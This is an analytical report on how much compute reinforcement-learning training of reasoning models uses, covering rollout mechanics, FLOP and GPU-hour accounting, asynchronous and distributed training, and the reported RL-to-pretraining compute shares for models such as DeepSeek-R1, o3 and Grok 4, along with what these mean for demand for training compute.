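# Reinforcement-learning compute in reasoning models and the demand for training compute

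## Two stages of training and the question of cheaper compute

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before answering. Developers build one in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages use computation, or "compute", on specialised chips, mostly GPUs.

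Compute gets cheaper as chips and software improve. Developers can then use more compute for training or keep the savings, and the choice depends largely on whether a bigger training run still produces a better model. For years that question was about pretraining, but it now applies to RL training as well.

### From predicting text to solving problems

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to grade the model's predictions, and training can use enormous amounts of text. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is based, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to work a problem through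 to the end.

Models learn that habit through RL training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model writes a solution and puts its final answer in a box. Each complete attempt, including the working, is called a rollout. The model then starts the same question afresh, and its attempts differ because it picks tokens partly at random. If it makes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used per question in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), some might reach the correct answer, 77, while one might leave out 2 and get 75, and another might count 1 as a prime and get 78.

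Next comes the grader, which here is a few lines of code. It extracts the number in the box and compares it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, however elegant or muddled the working. (DeepSeek's grader also gave credit for laying out the response in the required format, which this example leaves out.)

Say that 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, so the average reward is 0.25. DeepSeek's algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage", a measure of how much better or worse the rollout did than the rest of its group:

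advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training procedure changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It then repeats the cycle with other questions. If all 16 rollouts had been right, or all 16 wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the comparison, although the developer would still have paid for them.

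DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model, by RL alone. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts in total. Each rollout was initially limited to 32,768 tokens, and this limit later doubled. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

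The same method suits code, where a suite of tests can grade the model's program as a pass or a fail. It suits some other tasks less well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, gives the example of a robot arm learning to put a dish in a dishwasher, where a single attempt can take several minutes, so feedback is scarce. By contrast, a language model can produce many candidate mathematical proofs in parallel, and a proof assistant can check them automatically.

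After training, the developer runs the model to answer requests, which is called inference. A model that writes more reasoning for each request uses more inference compute. RL training also runs the model, to generate each rollout, but that compute counts as training compute because its purpose is to change the model.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) first showed the effect in a reasoning model. The accuracy of o1 on AIME rose smoothly with more RL compute, and also with more time spent thinking at inference. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pretraining.

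### Counting the compute

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A handy rule gives the cost of pretraining:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, which adds another 4 FLOP.

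DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of them on any given token. Only the 37 billion active parameters count towards training compute, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion would overstate the compute about eighteenfold.

Developers often report GPU-hours instead. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and converting it to FLOP requires knowing the chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a common level of precision. At 30% of that speed, it performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Epoch AI applied this method to the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which took 140,000 H100-hours, and estimated about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It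 cautioned that the 30% was an assumption carried over from other large training runs and that RL might achieve a different fraction.

The RL share is RL compute divided by pretraining compute for the same model, and it depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Suppose a developer spends 2 million GPU-hours on pretraining and 100,000 on RL training, using the same type of chip. The RL share is 5% in GPU-hours. But if the chips reach 40% of top speed in pretraining and only 20% in RL training, the share is 2.5% in FLOP. Both figures are correct, but GPU-hours are the better guide to how much hardware a developer needs, since a chip that is idle half the time costs as much to buy as a busy one. The two stages are at parity when the RL share, in whichever unit is used, reaches 100%.

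### What happens when the price falls

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and a developer buys 100 million of them, for $200 million. Then the price halves.

- If purchases rise threefold, to 300 million hours, spending rises to $300 million. Demand is elastic.
- If purchases rise by half, to 150 million hours, spending falls to $150 million. Demand is inelastic.

Demand is usually defined as elastic if the quantity bought grows by a larger percentage than the price falls. This works for small price changes but misleads for one as large as a halving. If the price falls by 50% and purchases rise by 50%, the percentages match, but spending drops by a quarter. Purchases have to double to keep spending level, so it is safer to look at spending directly.

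The developer uses more compute in both cases. Extra use that results from a resource becoming cheaper or more efficient is called rebound, and it can offset part of the saving or exceed it. If new chips do the same calculations on half the electricity, an unchanged workload uses half as much electricity. If the workload grows by half in response, electricity use falls only to 75% of its old level, so rebound cancels half the saving. If the workload triples, electricity use rises to 150% of its old level. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this last outcome for coal in 1865, when more efficient engines led Britain to burn more of it.

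In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to reasoning models and state that a direct rebound effect requires elastic demand. This is too strict, because a partial rebound only requires demand to rise somewhat when the price falls. Demand has to be elastic for total use of the resource to increase.

Wiesner and colleagues cite figures showing that the computation performed in the world's data centres grew by 550% from 2010 to 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. Efficiency therefore grew almost as fast as demand. These figures don't establish an elasticity of demand or the size of any rebound, because people also found new uses for computers in those years, and some of the growth would have happened at constant prices. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) concludes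 that better hardware and algorithms appear to have fuelled demand for training compute. That may well be right, but demand can rise alongside efficiency for other reasons, such as investors' willingness to fund larger models.

### Why a second stage could matter

If pretraining were the only stage and developers had already used most of the good text, halving the price of compute would give them little reason to double the size of a training run. Wiesner and colleagues describe roughly this situation, in which further scaling brought diminishing returns once models had absorbed most high-quality writing, and developers turned to smaller and more efficient designs. With compute at half the price, a developer could train much the same model for half the money. If the price fell because chips got faster, the developer would also need fewer chips. If this happened repeatedly over a few years,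 the largest training runs could become steadily cheaper and need less and less hardware.

Developers can also spend the savings on RL training. Because the model generates its own attempts, a developer with spare compute can run more or longer rollouts without waiting for people to write more text. Wiesner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have "virtually unbounded demand". Even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, they expect developers would probably put the gains into deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

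This claim goes further than the evidence offered for it. More compute has to improve the model by enough to justify the cost. If every further gain of a few points takes ten times the compute, a developer may stop buying more long before the scores stop rising. Rollouts also need tasks, and Epoch AI pointed out that suitable problems are limited and may be hard to write or generate in enough variety. The main question is therefore how fast the returns to RL training diminish, and whether the remaining gains are worth more than they cost as compute gets cheaper.

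RL training can make a training run smaller, at least for a time. Each earlier GPT generation had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. This was because post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) now improved models more per dollar than pretraining did. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers based on limited data, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind.

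OpenAI apparently did not need less compute as a result. Epoch AI put the company's spending on research and development compute, including experiments, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Total demand for training compute can grow even when the final run shrinks, because that run is only one part of it.

### Catch-up, higher demand and sensitivity to price

A surge in RL compute has at least three possible meanings, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

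The rapid growth in RL compute may be a one-off catch-up. RL training started from a very low base, so even very fast growth initially added little to total compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 to 110. At parity, the same increase would raise it from 200 to 1,100. Epoch AI therefore expected RL compute to grow very fast until it approached the scale of whole training runs, then slow to the growth rate of training compute in general, which was about fourfold a year at the time. Some of the catch-up also came from moving compute out of pretraining. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that RL "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining" during 2025. That shift can't continue indefinitely. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*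 (Lambert, 2026) presents an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training already takes most of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would leave little pretraining to displace.

Or it may be a lasting rise in demand, meaning that developers want more compute at any given price than they would for pretraining alone. This could remain true long after the catch-up ends.

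Alternatively, RL training may have made demand more responsive to price, so that a price cut now increases purchases more than it used to. An example with invented numbers, again halving the price, shows how this differs from a lasting rise in demand.

| | GPU-hours bought at $2 | GPU-hours bought at $1 | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 100 million | 150 million | $200 million to $150 million |
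| RL raises demand at every price | 200 million | 300 million | $400 million to $300 million |
| RL strengthens the response to price | 100 million | 300 million | $200 million to $300 million |

If RL raises demand at every price, the developer buys twice as much compute as it would have for pretraining alone. When the price halves, its spending still falls by a quarter, so cheaper compute reduces spending as it did before RL. Spending rises when the price falls only if demand responds more strongly to price.

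The catch-up has no row of its own because it can happen without a change in price. A developer could go from 100 million GPU-hours to 200 million over two years simply because it discovered that RL training works, while the price stayed at $2. Even rapid growth in RL compute is therefore weak evidence about elasticity. Better evidence would show how much a model improves when RL compute doubles, and how much developers and their customers will pay for that improvement.

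## Where the compute goes in a reinforcement-learning run

How much a model gains from extra RL compute depends partly on how much of that compute does useful work. RL training consists mainly of generating rollouts and updating the model. Generation needs only a third as much arithmetic per token as the update, but it often takes most of the time. Because of this mismatch, RL's share of training compute depends on whether compute is measured in arithmetic or time, and developers hope to move part of the work to cheaper chips.

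### One step, from questions to new weights

ScaleRL is a well-documented training recipe from researchers at Meta and several universities. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 80 Nvidia GB200 chips. Of these, 64 were generators, which run the model to produce rollouts, and 16 were trainers, which update it.

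Each step starts with 48 maths problems from a set of about 53,000. The generators write 16 rollouts for each problem, or 768 in all. A rollout can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. If the reasoning runs too long, the system inserts a sentence saying time is up, and the model has to answer. A checking program then gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1.

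Next, the system turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with the others on the same problem, as DeepSeek's algorithm does. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because the formula subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. ScaleRL's final version divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch instead, which made little difference in tests.

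The trainers then use the advantages to update the model's parameters, also called weights. They send the new weights to the generators, and the cycle repeats. ScaleRL excludes a problem from the update if all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed. It also permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

A developer with more compute can draw more problems per step, generate more rollouts per problem or run more steps. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures the generation budget by multiplying these three numbers. In its experiments, which used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. Going from 512 to 2,048 rollouts per problem brought no further gain.

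### Counting the FLOP

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The update takes about 6, as in pretraining, because the trainers have to run the finished rollout through the model again before they can work out the changes. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds these together:

RL compute ≈ 8 × parameters × rollout tokens

A token of RL therefore costs a third more than a token of pretraining.

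In the ScaleRL step, 768 rollouts of up to 14,336 tokens each make at most 11.0 million tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters would use 7.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This is close to a maximum, because many rollouts end early and ScaleRL doesn't train on all of them. The estimate leaves out reading the problems and some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which would add a little.

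The factor of 8 varies between recipes. Some recipes also run a frozen copy of the model over every rollout, to stop the new version drifting too far from the old one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts another 2 FLOP for this, making 10. Other recipes discard many rollouts before the update, so *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the two jobs separately:

RL compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens used in the update

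Generation accounts for 25% of the compute if every generated token is used in the update, and 77% if only one in ten is.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 89%, from training an 8-billion-parameter agent, a model that works through a task over many turns. Its count of generation tokens includes the text the agent reads as well as the text it writes, and reading can make up most of the tokens in such tasks. Prime Intellect, a company that builds RL software, mentions cases in *RL at 1T Scale* where the model reads four tokens for every token it writes.

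The GPU-hours are harder to explain than the FLOP. In most of the runs by Khatri and colleagues, the first 1,000 steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, or 1.5 per step. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 steps, or 13.5 per step, with a larger batch of 2,048. The main text describes these as prompts, but they are almost certainly rollouts, because the appendix lists the number beside the standard batch of 768, which counts rollouts. The run probably used the standard output limit, because its fitted curve matches the one listed for the larger batch, not the one for longer outputs.

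| | Standard run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per step | 768 | 2,048 |
| Output tokens per step, at most | 11.0 million | 29.4 million |
| FLOP per step, at most | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPU-hours per step | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| FLOP per second per chip, at most | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹³ |

The longest run used nine times as many GPU-hours per step for less than three times as many rollouts. Its rollouts were longer on average, which explains some of the difference, but the published figures don't account for all of it.

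In both runs, the chips did far less arithmetic than they could have. Even an H100, an older and slower chip than the GB200, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The standard run reached at most 13% of that rate per chip, and the longest run at most 4%.

This affects outside estimates of RL compute. Someone who knew only that the longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours might assume H100s running at 30% of top speed, as Epoch AI did for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and estimate 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting tokens gives at most 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, about an eighth as much.

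### Why the chips spend so much time waiting

To generate a token, a chip fetches the model's weights from memory and does only a little arithmetic with them. It has to finish that token before starting the next, so it fetches the weights again each time. Generation speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, rather than on how fast the chip can calculate.

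A chip can use each fetch for many rollouts by generating them at the same time. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the output of an H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model grew almost in proportion to the number of rollouts, up to 128 at once. Memory limits this number because the chip must store working data for each rollout, and longer rollouts need more of it. The update doesn't have this problem because the text already exists, so the training chips can process all its tokens together and keep their arithmetic units busy.

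Rollouts also vary greatly in length. If a chip starts 256 of them together, the short ones finish first, and the chip then fetches all the weights just to add one token to each of the few that remain. Meanwhile, the trainers may be idle. *DORA* (2026) puts generation at 50% to 80% of a step's duration.

Agents cause further delays because they wait for their tools. Each rollout needs at least one sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can run code. Patel and AJ (2025) note in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that most such environments run on servers without GPUs, so the model's chips and the sandboxes have to exchange messages throughout the task. The grader can also be slow, especially if it is another language model.

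*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) measured the combined effect on several large open models learning to fix software. The first run used a 235-billion-parameter model on 256 H200s, three-quarters of which generated rollouts. The trainers could process 2.75 rollouts per second but received only 1.95, so they waited about 30% of the time. The trainers ran at 10.5% of their top speed. To avoid waiting for slow rollouts, the system started more than it needed and dropped the unfinished ones once it had enough. It discarded 60% of the rollouts it started.

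In another run, the trainers waited 74% of the time, largely because the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, and the system filtered out those rollouts because they provided no learning signal. A third run had a straggler that took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours. When the team tried to run 960 rollouts at once, which exceeded the limits of its sandbox account, some sandboxes took an hour to start.

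These experiments used open-source software, and a leading developer with years of tuning may do better. *PRIME-RL*, which describes Prime Intellect's software, reports 38.46% of top speed with a 32-billion-parameter model on 24 H200s. But that figure was a peak, and the model was solving maths problems, which need no long exchanges with a sandbox.

### The same run in FLOP, hours and dollars

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of top speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL. (Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%, so the figure is clearly uncertain.) They convert FLOP to money with this formula:

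cost = FLOP / (top speed in FLOP per second × fraction achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a model gets 10²³ FLOP of pretraining and another 10²³ of RL, all on Nvidia's H800, which has a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The chips achieve 25% of that in pretraining and 10% in RL, and pretraining costs $2 per GPU-hour.

| | Pretraining | RL | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10²³ | 10²³ | 100% |
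| GPU-hours | 112,000 | 281,000 | 250% |
| Cost with RL at $2 per hour | $225,000 | $562,000 | 250% |
| Cost with RL at $1 per hour | $225,000 | $281,000 | 125% |

The two stages use the same number of FLOP, but RL needs two and a half times as much chip time. If the developer can get that time at half price, RL costs only a quarter more than pretraining. Using other values from Denain and Wu's main ranges, a FLOP of RL could take anywhere from 0.75 to 7 times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. RL's share of FLOP will therefore usually understate how much hardware it needs, by an amount outsiders can't easily calculate.

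Numerical precision further complicates the count. Chen and colleagues say it is common to generate rollouts with 8-bit numbers and train with 16-bit ones. Chips process 8-bit numbers faster, so two FLOP in the same RL run can take different amounts of time.

### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

In the simplest form of RL, the trainers wait for the last rollout to finish, and the generators then wait for the new weights. Asynchronous training lets both work at once. The generators put finished rollouts in a queue, and the trainers take a batch whenever one is ready. In PipelineRL, the method that ScaleRL also uses, the generators switch to new weights partway through a rollout, so the first tokens of a rollout can come from an older version of the model than the last.

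The drawback is staleness, the number of updates the model has gone through since a rollout was written. A stale rollout shows what an earlier version of the model would do, and correcting that version's habits may not help the current one. Piché and colleagues describe the trade-off as a product:

learning per hour = learning per rollout × rollouts per hour

If asynchronous training doubles the number of rollouts per hour but the model learns 10% less from each, the model still learns 1.8 times as fast.

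In the PipelineRL paper's own test on 128 H100s, PipelineRL reached the same scores about twice as fast as a method that alternated between generation and training. The speedup is approximate because the alternating method's speed was estimated from smaller trials. That method was stable with 32 updates per batch of rollouts, but training broke down at 64.

Moderate staleness seems to do little harm. Khatri and colleagues found that staleness limits of 4 and 8 updates worked equally well. However, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that larger lags slow early learning. It also distinguishes staleness that builds up while the model is writing a rollout from staleness that builds up in the queue. Better scheduling can shorten the queue, but a two-hour rollout will still span many updates.

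Developers therefore set an age limit and discard anything older. *ReFlow* (2026) calls the choice of limit a dilemma, since a low one leaves chips idle and a high one can destabilise training. The problem is worse with agents, because if the system pauses a long rollout and resumes it with newer weights, the updated model has to continue from half-finished edits in the sandbox that it might never have made. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

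### How far RL can use cheaper hardware

Pretraining a large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips, which must exchange data constantly because they all contribute to the same update. Rollouts are separate attempts, so the machines generating them don't need to coordinate. They receive new weights and send back finished rollouts. Patel and AJ conclude that RL needs a lot of compute, but not all in one place. If they are right, chips that are too slow or too isolated for pretraining could still do useful training work, and RL would cost less than the price of the best chips suggests.

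The clearest evidence comes from *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which compared two Nvidia chips, the H800, at $5.28 an hour, and the H20, at $1.85. The H20 is much weaker at arithmetic but has plenty of memory bandwidth. It was 2.72 times as cost-effective as the H800 at generating rollouts, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-effective at updating the model. Using each chip for the job it did best gave up to 1.5 times as much training for the same money, or the same training for up to about a third less. The tests covered only maths problems and models of up to 14 billion parameters. The results also depend on the H20's unusual design, so they don't show that old or cheap chips in general would work.

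Another possible source of compute is the inference chips that companies need only at the busiest hours. According to Patel and AJ, at least one AI developer generates synthetic training data on chips that would otherwise be idle, using compute they describe as effectively free. This is true only if nobody else wants the capacity, and there is less to spare as customers' use grows. Patel and AJ don't name the developer or say how much compute it used.

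Using chips in several places is harder, but it can help a developer who can't get enough of them in one. *HetRL* (2025) reports that adding mixed GPUs from other regions raised throughput to 1.09 to 1.77 times that of a single region's matching GPUs. Because the comparison adds hardware, it doesn't show that the extra chips were good value. Other systems keep the updates in one place and distribute only the generation. *ECHO-2* (2026) moves rollouts from data-centre clusters to distributed machines and limits staleness. *AuroraRL* (2026) places trainers and generators in different clouds, connected at 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed it assumes for a single data centre.

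The best-known public test is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained partly on computers contributed by volunteers around the world. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of runs with 256 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average. The contributors then needed another 22 to 29 minutes to produce enough checked rollouts for a batch, and the trainers took about 22 minutes to process it. These stages overlapped, so the trainers were rarely idle. Generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as the updates, so most of the work could happen outside the central cluster.

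The arrangement had drawbacks. The updates still ran on a trusted central cluster, and strangers' rollouts had to be checked in case somebody used a smaller model or cut the work short. The checks slowed generation by only about 1%. Contributors used weights at least two steps old, and each step contained eight updates. In a preliminary trial, a lag of up to four steps did no harm, but that trial used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and short outputs.

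The finished model was only slightly better than its starting model. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, barely changed on the 2025 AIME, and fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model having already been through extensive RL. The project is good evidence that scattered machines can supply the compute for an RL run, but weaker evidence that they can do so for a leading model or at a lower cost.

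Model size is the main obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take nearly four hours to send at INTELLECT-2's average speed. Prime Intellect reports steps of under five minutes for a model of about that size on 28 H200 servers in a cluster. At that pace, the weights would be about 45 steps out of date on arrival, well past the 16-step limit Chen and colleagues used. Slower steps, faster links or sending only part of the weights would reduce this lag.

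Rollouts also need more communication when the model is large. Prime Intellect splits each copy of such a model across a group of chips, often 32 or more, which have to exchange data at every layer. An isolated consumer GPU can't generate these rollouts. To make training more stable, the generators may also send the trainers a record of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handled each token. Sending this record can take tens of gigabits per second, far more than the links in INTELLECT-2 could carry.

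Prime Intellect itself trained its next model on a single cluster of 512 H200s in 64 interconnected servers. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes the model, a mixture-of-experts with 106 billion parameters. One company's choice isn't conclusive, but for now the case for cheaper chips inside or near a data centre is much stronger than the case for scattered ones.

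## How RL compute grew from a few percent to reported parity

RL accounted for just under 4% of the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025. Six months later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that showed roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The R1-Zero figure is based on published chip counts and hours, while the Grok 4 chart had no units. RL compute clearly grew fast, but any estimate of how fast depends on how far one trusts claims like xAI's.

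### DeepSeek's hours

The compute DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero is easiest to judge against what it used for the underlying model, V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's pretraining at 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours. All of V3's post-training, including RL, took 5,000, or about 0.2% of pretraining.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's RL training ran on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. That comes to about 101,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues round to 100,000 and put at 3.75% of pre-training compute. The run used about twenty times as many GPU-hours as all of V3's post-training, but fewer than V3's training on longer texts.

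R1, the version DeepSeek built for users, needed only about 80 hours of RL on the same number of chips. Those 41,000 GPU-hours are 1.5% of the total for V3's pretraining. But R1 also relied on R1-Zero's earlier RL run. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable solutions, and used V3 to tidy them up. It then trained R1 on these examples before starting R1's own RL. Together, the two RL runs used 5.3% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining.

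Before DeepSeek published its GPU hours, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL stage had generated about 2 trillion tokens and used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That would have cost about $1 million, or 20% as much as V3's pretraining. Epoch AI considered even this small, noting that leading developers often spent tens of millions of dollars pretraining a single model.

The real cost was lower still, at about $295,000 in total, assuming $2 per GPU-hour as DeepSeek did for V3. The R1-Zero run cost about $203,000, the R1 run about $82,000, and the 5,000 GPU-hours used to create fine-tuning data about $10,000. Erdil's estimate was more than three times the total and twelve times the cost of the R1 run alone.

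The token count was probably the main error. None of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could exceed 65,536 tokens, so the whole run generated at most 350 billion tokens. To reach 2 trillion, the average rollout would have needed about 375,000 tokens. R1's own run was less than half as long on the same number of chips, so it is unlikely to account for the difference.

The same limit allows a rough check on RL's share of FLOP. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 350 billion tokens take about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the FLOP used to pretrain V3. The true figure must be lower, because the limit was half as high for part of the run and many rollouts would have ended before reaching it.

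DeepSeek's hours cover only the final runs, not the experiments that led to them. Epoch AI noted in May 2025 that even the more open developers had said nothing about their research costs, which could far exceed the cost of the main run if a developer has to test many sets of problems and graders. So $295,000 is roughly the cost of repeating DeepSeek's final runs with a known recipe, and developing that recipe presumably cost more.

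Two other models from early 2025 had even lower RL shares. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used more GPU-hours of RL than R1-Zero, but Nvidia built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. Epoch AI's estimate of the RL compute is only about 0.4% of that.

The RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran for only 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI estimated from a graph that rollouts averaged about 10,000 tokens, which gives about 460 million tokens in total. It put the RL compute at under 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute.

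Before RL, Nvidia trained its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models therefore gained some of the benefits of RL that other companies had already done. Their low RL shares don't show how much RL a developer would need without such a model to learn from.

### Ten times more from o1 to o3

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. At the launch, OpenAI showed a chart of both models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The final version of o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1.

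The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured, but Epoch AI makes a good case that it was RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. If the axis had included pretraining, that version would have been barely pretrained and should have been hopeless at competition mathematics.

OpenAI's RL share probably rose about tenfold as well, because the pretrained model seems to have stayed the same. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen text, are consistent with this. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the loss was about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for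 o3.

Outsiders still don't know how much compute OpenAI spent on RL for o1 relative to pretraining. If it was 1%, the figure for o3 was about 10%, and if it was 5%, the figure for o3 was about 50%. Epoch AI used DeepSeek's R1 as a rough guide to o1 because the two models had similar scores. It thought o1 was probably larger, since o1 cost more to run, and a larger model needs more compute for the same number of tokens. OpenAI might also have been more or less efficient than DeepSeek.

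In a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He wrote that companies were now working to raise their spending to "hundreds of millions and billions". Amodei knew Anthropic's budget but presumably had to guess at the others.

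The RL share can also fall. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Nesov suggests that OpenAI first releases a newly pretrained model with little RL, then adds more in later versions. Judging from prices and knowledge cutoffs, Nesov thinks that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 share one pretrained model and that GPT-5.5 is based on a new, bigger one. If so, the RL share would have climbed over several releases and then dropped with GPT-5.5, even if OpenAI was using more RL compute than ever. This is guesswork from public clues, but it is a good reason not to expect the RL share to rise with every release.

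### The claims of parity

Khatri and colleagues call the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 "a similar leap" to the one from o1 to o3, but give no figures. In its July 2025 launch chart, xAI showed Grok 4's RL compute as about level with its pretraining compute. The chart has no numbers, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether it compares FLOP or GPU-hours, or whether it is drawn to scale.

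DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. That is at least two and a half times R1-Zero's 3.8% eleven months earlier. The comparison is rough because post-training includes work other than RL and DeepSeek gave only a lower bound.

When Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced its coding model Composer 1.5 in February 2026, it said that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. It did not disclose how much compute either stage used.

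| Model | Date | Reported RL compute or share | Unit | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 for all post-training; 0.2% | H800-hours | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | High |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 101,000; 3.8% | H800-hours | *DeepSeek-R1* | High |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 41,000; 1.5%, or 5.3% with R1-Zero | H800-hours | *DeepSeek-R1* | High |
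| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | 140,000; about 0.4% | H100-hours; share in FLOP | Epoch AI | High for hours, medium for share |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10 times o1 | Not stated | OpenAI's chart, read by Epoch AI | Medium |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | Under 10²⁰; under 0.01% | FLOP | Epoch AI | Medium |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | Not stated | xAI's launch chart | Low |
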